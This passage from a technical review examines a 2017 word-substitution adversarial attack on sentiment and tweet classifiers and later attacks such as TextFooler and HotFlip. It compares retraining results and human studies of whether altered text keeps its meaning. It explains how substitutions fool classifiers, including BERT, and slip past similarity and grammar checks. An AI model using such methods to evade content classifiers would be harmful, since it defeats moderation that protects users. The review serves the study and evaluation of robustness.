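A person would probably still call this review positive, because it also praises the story and recommends the film to "all us vampire lovers". It therefore passes as an adversarial example, but the sentence with the reviewer's main verdict now reads as an insult or a typing error, and "an 2 hours" is ungrammatical. The deletion also breaks the published rules, because "interesting" is an adjective, not an adverb.

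The second review is negative and had three changes in 50 words. "Plotless comedy" became "plotless funny", which puts an adjective where the sentence needs a noun. "Few and far between", which described the laughs, became "little and far between". The attack also inserted "greatly" before "meaningful", so the stories never become "a greatly meaningful whole", which is milder than saying they never become a meaningful whole at all. The review is still clearly negative. TextFool did worse on the same text. It deleted "never", which reversed the claim about the stories, and introduced the nonword "horrorible".

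In the tweet, the attack changed "charger broke and phone died" to "charger damage and phone died", which is ungrammatical but keeps the meaning. It is hard to see how a reader could check that the label was preserved, since neither version gives much indication of the author's gender. The correct label is a fact about the person who wrote the tweet, so no edit can change it, and keeping the label is a much weaker requirement for this task than keeping the meaning.

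The two example reviews suggest that the attack can fool the classifier while leaving a review's overall verdict recognisable. They don't support Samanta and Mehta's stronger claim, based on their IMDB results, that the method produces "semantically correct" text. Two reviews also can't show how often the verdict stays recognisable among the 90.64% whose classification flipped. A test like that of Liang and colleagues, who had asked students to classify altered texts, would have helped to show this.

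### Retraining

Samanta and Mehta also altered texts from the training set, retrained each classifier on them, and measured its accuracy again.

| Retrained on texts from | Accuracy on original test texts | Accuracy on altered test texts |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, with genre keywords | 78.00% | 78.46% |
| IMDB, without genre keywords | 78.81% | 78.21% |
| IMDB, TextFool | 68.14% | 68.08% |
| Twitter, new attack | 61.68% | 60.07% |
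| Twitter, TextFool | 61.82% | 61.34% |

After retraining, accuracy rose from 32.55% to 78.46% on IMDB film reviews altered with genre keywords, and from 50.10% to 60.07% on altered tweets. Samanta and Mehta conclude from the IMDB figures that the model "has generalized well after retraining".

Accuracy on the original reviews also rose by about four points, but this may have little to do with the attack. Retraining with TextFool lowered that accuracy by more than six points. If TextFool altered as few training reviews as test reviews, the classifier was retrained on hardly any new text, so a change of several points may reflect how Samanta and Mehta retrained it.

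Samanta and Mehta probably tested the retrained classifier on the altered texts they had made to fool the old one, since they refer to "the perturbed test set" and describe no new attack on the retrained classifier. Those texts exploit the old classifier's weaknesses. The retrained classifier may get them right but have weaknesses of its own, so better accuracy on them would not show that it is harder to fool.

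Samanta and Mehta say that they follow the evaluation of Goodfellow and colleagues, who did make a new attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image classifier on adversarial examples of handwritten digits, generating new examples against the current version of the model as it learned. An old model of the same kind, without this training, misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples made against it. The new model misclassified 17.9% of examples made against it and 19.6% of those made against the old model. The old model misclassified only 40.9% of the examples made against the new model, less than half its error rate on examples made against itself. Adversarial examples can thus be much less effective against a different model, even one not trained to resist them.

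The recovery on film reviews may also have another cause. The attack would have drawn on the same genre keywords for the training and test reviews, so the retrained classifier could have learned that, in altered reviews, these words go with the opposite label from the usual one. That would help against the old edits, but an attacker could compute new gradients and choose different words.

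## Later attacks and the tests of whether meaning survives

Samanta and Mehta's algorithm ranks the words of a text, proposes substitutes and tests whether the label has changed. Later attacks kept much of this procedure but checked the substitutes more strictly. From 2020 onwards, several research groups tested whether texts altered by these later attacks kept their meaning, and found that they often did not. The groups did not test the 2017 attack, so their findings apply to it only as far as the attacks are alike.

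### How later attacks changed the procedure

Samanta and Mehta first choose a word to change, then its substitute. *HotFlip* chooses both together by comparing the estimated rise in the loss for every possible swap at every position. In the invented example above, it would have replaced "story" with "yarn" and flipped the label in one edit.

HotFlip mainly swaps characters. Its word-level version allows a swap only if the two words have the same part of speech and their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.8. With these limits and at most two swaps, it produced just 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly.

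Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, dropped the ranking. Their black-box attack keeps 60 altered versions of a text, combines those closest to fooling the classifier, and substitutes another word in each combination. The substitutes come from "counter-fitted" word vectors, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A language model then removes candidates that don't fit the surrounding words. The attack flipped the classifier's label on 97% of the IMDB reviews they tried, changing 14.7% of the words on average.

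The attack most like the 2017 one is TextFooler (no relation to the TextFool baseline), which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* without citing Samanta and Mehta. It ranks words by deletion. Suppose that deleting a word lowers the probability of the current label from $a$ to $b$ in a two-class task:

| | Label stays the same | Label flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 contribution score | $a-b$ | $a-b+1$ |
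| TextFooler's score | $a-b$ | $2(a-b)$ |

Like the 2017 score, TextFooler's puts the words in order of the drop in probability, so the two rankings are the same.

The attacks differ more in how they choose substitutes. TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours of a word from the counter-fitted vectors, keeps those with the same part of speech and tries each one in the text. It compares the new text with the original using a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector, and rejects the substitute if the similarity score is too low. On IMDB, TextFooler cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to 0% by changing 3.5% of the words, and BERT's from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1%.

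Both groups also asked people to judge the altered texts. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers rated the difference from the original at 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), which the paper calls small, although it is close to the middle of the scale. Jin and colleagues used two judges for each task and 100 short film reviews. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time, and the average similarity rating was 0.91 out of 1.

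Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the 2017 attack. Tsai, Yang and Chen (2019) mention it in *Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification*, but they tested their own white-box attacks, also on a convolutional network trained on IMDB reviews. Their greedy attack changed the network's prediction on 65% of 500 reviews. In a survey of 15 volunteers, only 30% of the answers for this attack matched the original label. This is weak evidence about Samanta and Mehta's algorithm, because the survey used just two reviews and the greedy attack edits words in the order they appear instead of ranking them.

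*Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) reports a test of inserting an adverb before an adjective, a rule much like one of Samanta and Mehta's. The insertions lowered accuracy by about 3%, which suggests that this kind of edit does little damage by itself.

### Changing the sentiment

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argue that only a person can judge whether an altered text has kept its label. They compared six attacks and had crowd workers read short Yelp reviews altered by the best three: the word-level version of HotFlip, TextFooler and an attack by Tsai and colleagues. For each attack, the workers read 50 reviews at each of two strengths.

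Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment, and that stronger attacks preserve the sentiment less well. Their results don't fully support the second claim. For HotFlip and TextFooler, the workers agreed with the original label more often when the attack was stronger, though with only 50 reviews in each group, this could be due to chance.

The 2017 attack may also succeed by changing what a review means. Like HotFlip, it selects the substitute that should raise the loss most, which may well be a word that reverses the reviewer's verdict if the candidate pool contains one. The genre keywords add to this risk because they need not be synonyms.

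Xu and colleagues found that similarity scores from a sentence encoder broadly matched the workers' views on whether an altered review was a good paraphrase. But a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable English rated word salad as very acceptable, so researchers need to check a language model against human judgments before using it to assess altered text.

### Asking directly about meaning

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues list Samanta and Mehta's attack among those meant to preserve meaning and grammar, stay close to the original wording and avoid suspicion. They tested two other attacks with the same aims, TextFooler and one by Alzantot and colleagues.

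Crowd workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set the threshold at 4 (agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

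These ratings look much worse than those in the original papers, probably partly because the question was worded differently. The earlier studies asked how similar the texts were, and Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words. Morris and colleagues didn't ask workers to label the texts, so their study doesn't contradict the earlier finding that readers usually gave altered reviews the original label.

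They then made TextFooler stricter by adding a grammar checker and using people's judgements to set minimum similarities of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. On IMDB, the average rating for preserving meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06, but the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. Most of the fall came from the minimum for word similarity, because removing it raised the success rate to 87.1%.

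Samanta and Mehta set no such limit, and their success rate might also have fallen sharply if they had. Their average spaCy scores were below 0.98, but scores from different encoders aren't directly comparable.

### How many attacks are valid?

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated that 96–99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They studied four attacks on BERT:

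- TextFooler;
- PWWS, which takes synonyms from WordNet;
- BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context;
- BAE, which also uses BERT for this, and which *BAE* (2020) introduced in versions that replace words, insert them or do both.

Workers judged 100 substitutions from each attack, each shown with a few surrounding words. Hauser and colleagues counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was at least 5 out of 7, or "somewhat agree" that the meaning was the same. They counted an attack as valid only if all its substitutions were. If $p$ is the share of valid substitutions and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, then

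$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\,p^i$$

For TextFooler, $p$ was 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. The estimated chance was about 4% when averaged over the number of words that TextFooler actually changed.

The formula assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. They argue that the true share is probably lower, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes made together than the same changes made separately. But it could be higher if valid substitutions tend to occur in the same texts. For example, if 48% of substitutions are valid in half of the texts and none are valid in the other half, the average is still 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks are valid, twice the share given by the formula.

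The definition is also strict, because a single bad substitution makes an attack invalid even if the reviewer's verdict is still clear. By this standard, the vampire review in which "a real winner" became "a real whiner" would probably fail.

Hauser and colleagues found in their data that substitutions with higher similarity scores were much more likely to be valid. But they object to the thresholds of Morris and colleagues because these exclude many lower-scoring substitutions that people accepted. If they are right, the 13.9% success rate on IMDB may underestimate how often a valid attack exists.

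They also found that TextFooler applies its similarity limit by comparing each new version with the previous one, so the text can drift from the original in small steps. Comparing every version with the original, at the same thresholds, cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 25% on news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. The 2017 algorithm has no similarity check during the search, so its text can drift too.

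Hauser and colleagues also found that the attacks often replaced words typical of the correct class with words typical of another. They remark that nobody would be surprised if this fooled a bag-of-words model. The finding fits the 2017 attack particularly well because Samanta and Mehta's network took word counts as its input, and their genre keywords are typical of the opposite class by design. Their attack may therefore owe much of its success to the weakness that spammers had exploited in naive Bayes filters.

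### Are the synonyms really synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, studied where the bad substitutions come from. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" can become "commend", but not "urge", which is a synonym only in another sense. Chiang and Lee used software to identify the sense of each word that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 news texts. Of 26,600 substitutions, 5,398 (about 20%) were synonyms in the right sense, while about 75% were synonyms in a wrong one. No human readers checked these results, and both the software and WordNet make mistakes.

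This probably applies to the synonyms in the 2017 attack too, since Samanta and Mehta, unlike Karlberger and colleagues, don't mention choosing between senses.

Chiang and Lee also tested whether similarity scores would catch bad substitutions. They replaced between one and ten words in each text and measured the similarity with the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Even replacing words with random common ones mostly left the score above 0.8, and many attacks use a minimum score of around 0.85 or lower.

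This is compatible with the correlation Hauser and colleagues found, because a score can separate generally poor substitutions from generally good ones and still miss a reversal of meaning. Sentence encoders therefore have the same weakness as the averaged word vectors that Samanta and Mehta used.

Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee inserted an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms per text into correct news texts, but the checker that Morris and colleagues had used reported only 0.97 errors per text. The stricter version of TextFooler may therefore have produced more ungrammatical text than its recorded error rate of zero suggests.

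### The largest study of readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The gap of about 17 percentage points is a better measure of the damage than the 28% of altered texts they mislabelled, because people also disagree with the labels of some originals.

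Four of the attacks also appear in the study by Hauser and colleagues. The first two columns below come from that study, and the last comes from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Attack | Valid substitutions | Estimated valid attacks | Altered texts given the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | just under 4% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% |
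| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% |

The two studies used different texts but ranked the attacks in the same order. They also show that preserving a text's label is much easier than preserving its meaning. TextFooler's 85.9% for preserving labels was not significantly different from the result for unaltered texts, but participants gave it only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning. Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals.

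Samanta and Mehta expected that making few edits would preserve both meaning and grammar. Dyrmishi and colleagues found some support for this, as texts with more changed words were less clear and more suspicious to readers. However, the number of changes had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the correct label, so which words the attack changes may matter more than how many.

These results are harder to extend to the other edits in the 2017 attack. The study covered only attacks that replace words, in texts of at most 50 words. It doesn't show how readers would react to deleted or inserted adverbs, or to a few changes in a review of several paragraphs, where the unaltered sentences might make the verdict clearer.

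The classifiers in all these studies also predate the large language models in use in 2026, so the success rates may not hold for current models. Jin and colleagues found that more accurate models were generally harder to fool and required more changes to the text. If that pattern continues, an attack on a current model might have to damage the text more to succeed.

### When an attacker can ignore meaning or fluency

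Not every attacker needs to meet all these standards. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing illegal PDFs, whose readers know the file has been altered and don't mind as long as they can still understand it. Someone posting abuse may likewise not care about grammar if the insult is still clear. Dyrmishi and colleagues also say the right criteria depend on the attacker's purpose, and ask researchers to state which situation they assume.

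An ungrammatical text from the 2017 attack could therefore still be useful to an attacker. But this doesn't support Samanta and Mehta's claim, because they set out to preserve meaning and avoid detection.

### Retraining

Unlike Samanta and Mehta, as far as their paper shows, later researchers attacked their retrained models again. The results were mixed.

Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to their training data. A model trained on this data classified nearly all of the altered reviews correctly but was no more resistant to a new attack on the test reviews.

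Jin and colleagues found that retraining raised BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues tried the same approach with five random starting points and found no significant change on average. Because the results varied so much between runs, they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model and happened to see a gain.

When Hauser and colleagues retrained classifiers on TextFooler's examples, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 56% on news articles but rose from 90% to 95% on Yelp reviews. Swapping important words for random near neighbours during training takes less computation and worked better on both datasets, lowering the attack's success rate to 52% on news articles and 30% on Yelp reviews.
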